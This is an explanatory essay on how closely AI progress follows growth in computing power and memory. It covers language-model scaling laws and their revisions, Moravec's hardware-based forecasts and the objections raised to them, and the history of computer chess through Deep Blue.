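# How closely AI progress follows growth in computing power and memory, and what its plateaus show

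## How computing power, memory and AI performance are measured

Between the chess programs of the late 1950s and the language models of 2026, the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) programs became many orders of magnitude faster. One account attributes most of AI's progress to this growth, and holds that AI systems improve at the pace at which their builders get more computing power and memory. Forecasters like this claim because companies order chips and plan data centres years ahead, whereas nobody can predict when an invention will come. But in some periods AI seemed to stand still while computers got faster, and people disagree about whether the hardware, the methods or the tests were responsible.

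Testing whether AI progress follows growth in computing power and memory requires a measure of hardware and a measure of performance. Researchers use several of each, and these differ enough that the choice of measures can determine the conclusion.

### Compute and memory

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Older histories use millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a measure of speed that has to be multiplied by running time to give the total number of instructions. Training compute is used while the system learns, and inference compute is used whenever somebody runs the system afterwards.

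A language model's training compute can be estimated from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. In pretraining, the model adjusts a large set of numbers, its parameters, as it learns to predict the next token (a piece of text, often part of a word). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to process one token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, roughly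 800 times as much as for Chinchilla.

Two measures of memory matter to the claim. Capacity is the amount of data that a chip, or a group of linked chips, can hold, and bandwidth is the rate at which data move between the memory and the arithmetic units. The parameters of a model of Chinchilla's size, at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the hardware has to read all of them once. At a bandwidth of 3.5 terabytes per second that takes 40 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 25 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators reduce the effect of this limit by serving many users each time the parameters are read, but a count of FLOP alone can still mislead. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the year's growth in capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) at 4.6×, compared with 2.6× for compute capacity.

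The current growth rates of compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. "Frontier" models are the leading ones when they are released.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | since 2024 |
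| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | since 2023 |

The gap between the top row and the bottom one is mostly money. The same dashboard has training costs rising 3.5× a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5. So when people attribute AI progress to "hardware", they are talking in large part about the willingness of investors to buy more of it. The gap between the top row and the middle one looks harder to sustain. If the largest training runs keep growing at 5× while the supply of new chips grows at 2.5×, each record run has to take a larger share of the world's chips or go on for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. (The periods differ, though, and chip sales grew about 6× in 2023.)

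Performance per dollar also rose unevenly. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. This ratio rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average growth rate of 49% (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%) covers both periods, and a forecast based on either one alone would have been badly wrong. The series runs through 2025 and uses the peak speeds in the chips' specifications, while real speed depends on software, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

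### Four measures of performance

Elo, used for chess and Go, is the oldest scale still in use. It rates players by their results against one another. When two ratings differ by d points, the higher-rated player has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 200 means about three to one. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within a pool of players who play each other or share opponents.

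Testers measure pretraining progress by a model's loss on text it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one tenth, the loss would be 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 10 in these two cases, so loss is also called log-perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes log-perplexity as the company's primary gauge of progress in pretraining.

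A model's loss depends on the test text and on how the developer cuts text into tokens, so losses are rarely comparable between two companies' models. Loss also leaves out anything that happens after pretraining. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI concedes, among other weaknesses, that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

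The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures ability more directly. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. This lets it compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though no single test suits both. As with Elo, only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

The time horizon measures AI performance in an easily understood unit, the time people need to do a task. METR, a research group in Berkeley, finds how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A stricter version requires 80% success and gives shorter horizons. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the horizon overstates what a model can do in an office, because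 tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real work. This objection affects how to interpret a horizon of a given length, but it doesn't settle whether horizons grow with compute.

The same series of models can gain a constant number of ECI points each year while its time horizon doubles every few months. Whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" therefore depends on the scale, and people who disagree about which it is are often using different scales.

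### Two relations between compute and performance

In the simpler relation, performance rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold rise in compute: P = a + b·log₁₀C. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces steady growth in performance. For example, if a tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points to a test score and compute grows 5× a year, or 0.70 of an order of magnitude, the score rises by 7 points every year.

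If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, by 0.17 of an order of magnitude a year. By the same formula, the score on the imaginary test would then rise by 1.7 points a year, a quarter of the earlier pace. With a logarithmic relation, the score does not plateau as long as compute keeps multiplying, but each further 10 points requires ten times as much compute as the previous 10.

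Loss falls with compute, C, according to a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α). L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula without a floor and found an exponent of 0.050. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute, or almost nine years of growth at 5× a year. With an exponent this small, the curve is hard to tell from a logarithmic one over the range anyone can test, because successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by about 11, 10, 9 and 8 hundredths of its starting value.

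That 11% refers to the total loss. Fits that include a floor give a larger exponent for the reducible part of the loss, about 0.15 to 0.18, so ten times the compute removes roughly a third of that part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys the published exponents, attributes the apparent conflict to whether the exponent describes total or reducible loss. Including the floor makes a large practical difference, as the history of the formula shows.

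### The scaling laws and their revisions

A scaling law is a fitted formula of this type. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces the observation to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and credits Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic version for language. Kaplan's group trained Transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a smooth line as they increased compute over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly affected it. They saw no bend at the upper end, but noted that the line had to bend before the loss reached zero.

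The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models and fitted

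L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for a model of finite size and the third the penalty for finite data. Their result was that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test it they built Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. For the claim that progress follows compute this is an inconvenient experiment, since performance rose and compute did not.

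Their fit also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the formula did not match them. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded an exponent too coarsely. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69, with exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. The correction supports the paper's main conclusion, because the faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

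*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two teams' advice to how they counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small model. Pearce and Song used the corrected Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves at the older study's model sizes and counted parameters the way Kaplan had. They got an exponent of 0.78 for the growth of model size with computing power, close to the original 0.73. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 on loss is also explained by the small models and by a formula that had no floor on loss.

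With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which only 0.16 is above the floor and can be reduced. Ten times the compute, well divided between model size and data, would lower the loss to about 1.92, a fall of less than 3%. The law without a floor predicts a fall of 11%. Neither formula covers how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities, so the smaller fall does not by itself mean a smaller improvement.

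It is unclear how far these formulas can be trusted beyond the data they were fitted to. In the best-known success, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used for the fit, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the formula often fits worse than a small neural network does, and that leaving out the floor leads to severe underestimates of the exponents. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), the floor dominates the formula at very large compute budgets, so the formula no longer helps in choosing between training plans. There is also no settled explanation of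 why loss follows a power law. The law is best treated as a good description of one training recipe at a time, within the range where it has been measured.

### What "progress tracks compute" can mean

People who say that progress tracks compute may be making any of three claims, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The weakest evidence that AI progress follows compute is that both have risen over the same years. Almost anything else that grew exponentially in that period would show the same correlation. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calls it a little suspicious that time horizons, AI companies' revenue and effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) all grow about tenfold a year, but allows that this may be a coincidence. The correlation alone can't show whether revenue drives compute, capability drives revenue, or all three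 follow from general enthusiasm.

A stronger, causal claim is that adding compute while holding the method fixed improves performance by a predictable amount. The evidence for this is good because researchers can test it directly, as the scaling-law studies did. The GPT-4 forecast was a successful prediction from such an experiment. These results establish the claim for loss, within a given training method.

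Forecasters most need to know how much of the progress in a given period came from compute and how much from better methods. In its 2024 analysis of training runs, Epoch AI credited larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. If that is right and the two contributions simply add, progress without compute growth would continue at about a third of its speed. But the contributions may interact. Chinchilla's method was to allocate the same compute differently, and the formula implies that the gain from doing so changes with the amount of compute. Each share is therefore an estimate for a particular period and may differ in others.

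More compute can cause AI progress even if it accounts for only a small share of that progress. *METR Time Horizons* argues that AI capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because companies found new training methods that improved capabilities with a fraction of total training compute. If so, compute would account for less of the progress, but the effect of ten times the compute on a fixed method would be the same.

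### Three causes of a plateau

A plateau is a period in which a stated measure of performance barely rises. Three different things can produce one.

If hardware has stalled, the compute behind the leading systems is also flat, and an old program improves when run on a faster machine. The relevant measure is the compute builders actually used, which can differ from what was available on the market. Epoch AI found that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed around 2018, to about 4.2× a year. One possible explanation, which Epoch AI is not confident in, is that researchers had until then run small experiments on a fraction of the machines available to them, and that they used up this slack. If so, the earlier growth owed as much to a change of habits as to better chips.

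A plateau may mean that the method has reached its limit. In that case, compute keeps rising while several independent measures stay flat, and a different method does better on the same hardware. The language models of 2020 to 2022 are a small example. With training data held at 300 billion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that loss cannot fall below about 1.95, however many parameters the model has. Gopher's predicted loss was already 2.00. A laboratory that kept enlarging its models on the same data would have seen progress level off as its spending rose, and might have concluded that language models could not improve further, when they needed more training text.

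A measure may also fail to register progress. A multiple-choice exam with four options has a floor at 25%, the score expected from guessing, and a ceiling at 100%, or somewhat lower if the answer key contains mistakes. Improvements in ability below the floor or above the ceiling don't change the score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of the ceiling in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and METR could place its time horizon only somewhere between 5 and 66 hours. A better model might have received much the same estimate. The sign of an insensitive measure is that scores on a harder test, or on a test of a different ability, keep rising over the same period.

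The most informative experiments run the old method on new hardware and the new method on old hardware, to separate the effects of the two. Historians of AI can sometimes do this because old programs survive and old machines are easy to emulate. Nobody can afford many such runs for the largest language models, so researchers have to infer the effects from the pattern across several measures.

A plateau can also have more than one cause. If compute growth fell from 5× to 1.49× a year, the logarithmic relation between compute and performance would still give progress at a quarter of the former pace. On a noisy test, two years of such slow progress could easily look like no progress.

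## AI research on one-MIPS computers, 1960 to 1998

The longest AI plateau blamed on hardware lasted from about 1960 to 1990. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of his career working during this period. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he claimed that AI programs improve "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". He thought AI had progressed slowly because the field's computers had hardly become faster.

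Moravec had held this view for over twenty years. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that an intelligent nervous system was a million times as powerful as the computers of the day, and he thought that electronics could close the gap within a decade. The 1998 paper added a history of the stall, results from the 1990s and a forecast for cheap machines.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

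According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs had about 1 MIPS throughout. He attributes this to funding. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, but the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept paying for AI as a precaution, with enough money to buy medium-sized machines. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories used ageing PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but many more groups shared it, and they bought VAX minicomputers and later Sun workstations.

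Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the price of the machines available to AI researchers at roughly $10 million in the 1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper about as fast as the budget for each machine shrank, so the machines' speed stayed about the same. The appendix to his paper gives more exact figures.

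| Machine | Year | MIPS | Price in 1997 dollars | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | 0.05 | 10.3 million | AI centres, 1950s |
| DEC PDP-1 | 1960 | 0.12 | 710,000 | AI laboratories, 1960s |
| DEC PDP-10 | 1968 | 0.66 | 2.2 million | AI laboratories, 1970s |
| DEC VAX 11/780 | 1977 | 1.0 | 464,000 | AI groups, early 1980s |
| Sun-3 | 1986 | 2.1 | 14,100 | Individual researchers, late 1980s |
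| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 8.8 | 23.7 million | Supercomputing |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 150 | 24.5 million | Supercomputing |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | 824 | 14.5 million | Supercomputing |

In these figures, the speed of AI researchers' computers rises slowly, whereas Moravec's text describes it as constant. From the PDP-1 to the Sun-3, speed grew about 17-fold in 26 years, doubling every six and a half years. Researchers had to share a PDP-10, but a Sun-3 served one person, so the gain for an individual was larger than the table suggests. The hundred-thousandfold growth only makes sense as growth in power per dollar, because the fastest machines in the appendix improved about 2,500-fold between 1959 and 1985. Still, a large gap in speed did open between the fastest computers and the ones AI researchers used.

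In Moravec's history, the first disappointment came while AI had the biggest computers available, and budgets shrank afterward. Slow progress was therefore a cause of the hardware stall, and perhaps also an effect of it. This makes the "AI winters", the periods when funders lost interest in the field, harder to count as evidence that progress stops when computing power stops growing. Moravec argues that even the largest machines of that time were much too small, so the early money could not have bought enough computing power.

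### McCarthy's objection and the vision ladder

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought AI lacked the necessary theory. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could achieve it if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

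McCarthy also made a practical argument from Moravec's own estimates, which implied that a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to fully process one picture of a million points. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only obstacle, he could have run the machine for two days and demonstrated a slow but working vision program.

This is a good argument, and the hardware account is only a partial answer to it. The PDP-10 in Moravec's appendix had 0.56 megabytes of memory, so a million-point picture at one byte a point would not have fit in it. Nobody writes a working vision program on the first attempt, and at two days a picture, a researcher gets fewer than 200 attempts a year. A slow computer therefore delays the discovery of methods as well as the running of programs. These limits don't prove that a brute-force program would have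 worked, and McCarthy denied that anyone knew of brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

Moravec's best evidence comes from computer vision, a field he worked in. He matched each task to the speed a computer needs to do it in real time.

| MIPS | Vision task | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of computer vision |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
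| 100 | Follow roads and other moderately unpredictable features | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo-vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The bottom row is the slow demonstration that McCarthy had asked for. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer executes in 3.6 seconds. The method already worked, and a faster machine would make it quick enough for a robot to use, so the hardware account is hard to dispute for that task. The ladder as a whole is weaker evidence, because Moravec assembled it afterwards from successes and rounded each row to a power of ten. It includes no tasks that remained unsolved on machines that should have been fast enough.

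### The rise to 500 MIPS

Moravec says the power available to a single AI program doubled every year after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. His starting point is imprecise, since he treats 1 MIPS as normal in 1990 but his appendix lists a personal computer of that year with 12.5 MIPS for $2,900. He credits the faster machines with programs that read text and recognised speech, vehicles that drove themselves across the country, and a mathematical proof.

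The proof is the easiest case to check against Moravec's theory. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the run would have taken nearly five years, so no one with a VAX would have tried it. But a Cray-1, available from 1976, could have executed as many instructions in twelve days. Either the people who could have written EQP had no access to a Cray, or nobody yet knew how to write it. Moravec's account depends on the first explanation, but the proof alone cannot show which is correct.

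Methods for recognising text and speech changed as computers got faster. The first good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, and they used hand-built feature detectors. Above 100 MIPS, such programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned entirely from examples. Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser Sphinx II, which ran in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings.

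Moravec argues that fast hardware made learning worthwhile, because a 100-MIPS program weighs many hypotheses with many parameters, and a learning procedure sets those parameters better than an overworked programmer. This is plausible, and it means that more computing power helps partly by making new methods practical. His cases therefore can't separate the effect of faster hardware from the effect of new methods. He reports no test of the old hand-built programs on the computers of 1998, which would have shown how much speed alone contributed.

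### Hanson's two objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer AI progress was supposed to depend on. If it depends on the median researcher's machine, he pointed out, a funder could speed up AI greatly by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the largest machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show that this machine had not become more powerful either. Hanson thought that some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

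Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer. Most of the few supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and chess programs got time on them only because manufacturers were testing the machines before delivery. A handful of AI laboratories got Connection Machines but made little use of them. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

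Moravec calculated that firing the researchers at 99% of AI sites and giving their equipment to the remaining 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political reaction would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that even after a 90% cut, the remaining 1% of researchers would each have more than before, so by Moravec's logic the plan was still a good idea.

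Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and sketched a model. In it, a thousand researchers with 100-MIPS workstations, whose power doubles every year at the same cost, have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10-million supercomputers have enough in year 14, provided that ten people can make all the discoveries in that time. He didn't believe they could, because discoveries take trial and error, and getting lucky takes "enough lottery tickets". Hanson said the model still lacked its main component, a function that gives the rate of successful trials based on the number of researchers and the computers they have.

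Moravec's factual reply holds up. He had good reasons to say that mainstream AI went without the fastest computers, and Hanson's only counterexample was the Connection Machine. But the concession weakens the claim, because compute determines the rate of progress only as long as enough people are making enough attempts. A forecaster has to know whether that will continue.

The forecast also moves by about twenty years depending on whether it uses the median computer or the largest. Moravec thought the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of a human brain's computing power and would pass it in a decade. But he put human-level machines in the 2020s because he assumed nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person.

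Hanson also objected to the choice of fields. He argued that progress had followed machine speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected them to need fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought the main shortage was knowledge, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, cited the "fifth generation" AI project, whose promoters had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, but which had produced little.

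Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether the claim about hardware covered the work of acquiring those terabytes. Moravec never directly answered, though he agreed that bigger systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that, for reasoning, it could seem plausible that the hardware was already sufficient and only the concepts were missing, but he called the same idea preposterous for sensing.

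The knowledge objection has held up, though not in the form that the researchers Hanson described would have wanted. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which at roughly four bytes each is over five terabytes of text. Training extracted the knowledge from that text without anyone having to write it down as rules, and it took far more compute than any laboratory of the 1980s could have bought. So Moravec was right that knowledge and computing power go together. But people had written the text for their own purposes, and its supply did not depend on how fast AI researchers' computers were, so a 1998 forecast based on hardware alone could not have accounted for it.

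### From a retina to a brain

Moravec's figure for the brain starts with the retina, whose function he could compare with that of a robot vision program. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work is therefore worth

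1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Hans Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS because it has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. He estimated its memory at 100 million megabytes by counting one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. As support, he cited the strength of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess alone.

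The doubtful step is scaling up from the retina to the brain. In the same peer commentary, Anders Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but a smaller ratio makes it too large. Sandberg's own estimate, from a rough count of signals between groups of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He admitted that the retina, which has to be thin and transparent, might be untypical in either direction.

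The estimates in this one exchange span a factor of ten thousand. If computers double in power every year, they grow by that factor in only 13 years, so a forecaster can name a decade even when the target is very uncertain.

He expected $1,000 computers to reach the target in the 2020s, and home computers to have 100 million MIPS before 2030. The newest machine in his appendix, a 1997 personal computer, provided 119 MIPS per $1,000, so about twenty doublings remained. Doubling every year would have reached the target by 2017, and doubling every 20 months would have reached it by 2030.

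Moravec's earlier forecasts had changed a good deal. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer as powerful as the brain in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in about twenty years, given the sort of effort that weapons laboratories made. In the mid-1980s, he settled on a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. The dates slipped mostly because the price he thought anyone would pay fell by a factor of more than a million over this period, though his estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold, from 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations a second.

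### The forecast and today's chips

In an early test for the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) converted 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second, using an empirical relation between the two measures in real computers. At 2015 prices, that much computing cost about $3 an hour. She concluded that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

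One could reply that Moravec was waiting for a $1,000 machine. Grace found this threshold hard to understand, since such a machine costs $0.16 an hour if it works 40 hours a week for a few years. She expected someone to build a human-level AI once the hardware cost $1 million. Moravec had become more cautious by 2009, when, as Grace notes, he wrote that cost reductions had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

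The original date proved more accurate than the revised one. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, with a specified peak speed of about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, converts $1,000 in 1998 to about $2,230 today. The card alone is therefore within the budget, and it exceeds the speed target by a factor of three on Grace's conversion, or almost exactly matches it if one operation counts as one instruction. Its 32 gigabytes of memory are only about one three-thousandth of Moravec's figure.

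Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, calls Moravec's sentence about AI keeping pace with hardware one of the most consequential in the literature, and warns against betting against him. The match with the graphics card is weaker support for that sentence than it looks. It confirms that the price of computing fell for almost three decades at about the rate Moravec expected, which many engineers had doubted, but not his estimate of the computing power a brain needs, since the card would have the same speed whatever that figure was. Grace lists rival estimates for emulating a brain that run from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second. Human-level AI also did not appear at $3 an hour in 2015, which counts against the idea that enough hardware alone will produce it.

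The operations also differ. Moravec rated computers on standard mixed workloads, and Sandberg had warned that MIPS might be of little use for comparing machines of very different design. A graphics card approaches its peak speed only when it applies one operation to thousands of numbers at once, as did the Connection Machine from which Moravec got 40 MIPS. Most of the work in neural networks suits such a chip, but the robot programs of the 1990s often did not. Moravec had expected AI to run on general-purpose computers. When another commentator, Dan Clemmensen, suggested specialised circuits in 1998, Moravec replied that their advantage might be fleeting.

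His estimate also covers only running a mind. A computer that does 3 × 10¹³ operations a second has enough arithmetic to run a model of Chinchilla's size at about 200 tokens a second, if memory isn't the limit. The same computer would need about 21,000 years to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moravec did foresee that big computers "at the factory" would do the learning and pass the results to cheaper ones, and suggested that the big computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the machine in a robot. A computer that powerful would still have needed 21 years. AI companies trained their models faster by buying enormous numbers of chips, whereas Moravec in 1998 preferred to wait for cheaper computers, because money bought "merely linear increases" in power.

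## Computer chess, 1957 to today

Chess programmers often had faster machines than the other AI researchers in Moravec's history, and some built their own circuits. Their programs rose from novice strength in 1957 to well above the human world champion. Elo ratings exist for the whole period and many old programs still run, so researchers can test old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, which they could not do in Moravec's vision and speech cases.

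### Why each further move costs so much

Nearly all chess programs follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains how it works. The program lists its legal moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on to a set depth. An evaluation function then scores each final position by how good it is for the program, usually in units of a pawn. The program works backwards from these scores, choosing the highest on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's, to find the move with the best guaranteed outcome.

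The number of positions grows exponentially with depth. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four plies (single-player moves) ahead would mean examining 10⁴ positions, and six plies would mean 10⁶. Programs avoid much of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. A program that examines the best moves first can look about twice as deep for the same number of positions, but the growth is still exponential. Hsu estimates that searching four more plies multiplies the number of positions by up to a thousand, which is between five and six times per ply.

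In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much each extra ply of search added to playing strength, by having versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different depths. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports his result as about 200 Elo per ply for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. It also cites an estimate that each extra ply requires six times the speed. A tenfold speed-up therefore adds log 10 / log 6 = 1.3 plies, or about 257 Elo. This is the logarithmic relation between compute and performance, and it arises in chess because each extra ply multiplies the computation required. Above 2,000 Elo, however, Thompson found that each further ply added less.

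Better search methods can improve a chess program as much as a much faster machine would. A program that searches to a fixed depth may stop halfway through an exchange of pieces and count a pawn as won when it is about to lose its queen. Quiescence search continues through the captures until one side has none left or would do better not to capture. According to Hsu, an early measurement showed that this was worth four extra plies of ordinary search. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by two to four, whereas four extra plies multiply it by up to a thousand, so it reduced the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 250 to 500.

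### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It grew out of an attempt by Hsu, who designed its chips, to find out what speed alone could do by making a machine like Belle run a thousand times faster. The 1997 version had 30 processors controlling 480 special chess chips. It examined 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for each move, and searched about 12 plies deep, with some forcing lines extended to 40. Hsu estimated that the work on one position would take up to 40,000 ordinary instructions. At that upper figure, Deep Blue was equivalent to about 8 million MIPS, compared with Moravec's figure of 3 million.

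Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov in 1996. An earlier Deep Blue was level with him after four games of their match, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. In 1984 the chess master David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz, a program running on a Cray supercomputer, 4–0, although the two were of comparable strength. Hsu attributes both defeats to gaps in the machines' knowledge of chess, which a human opponent could learn to exploit.

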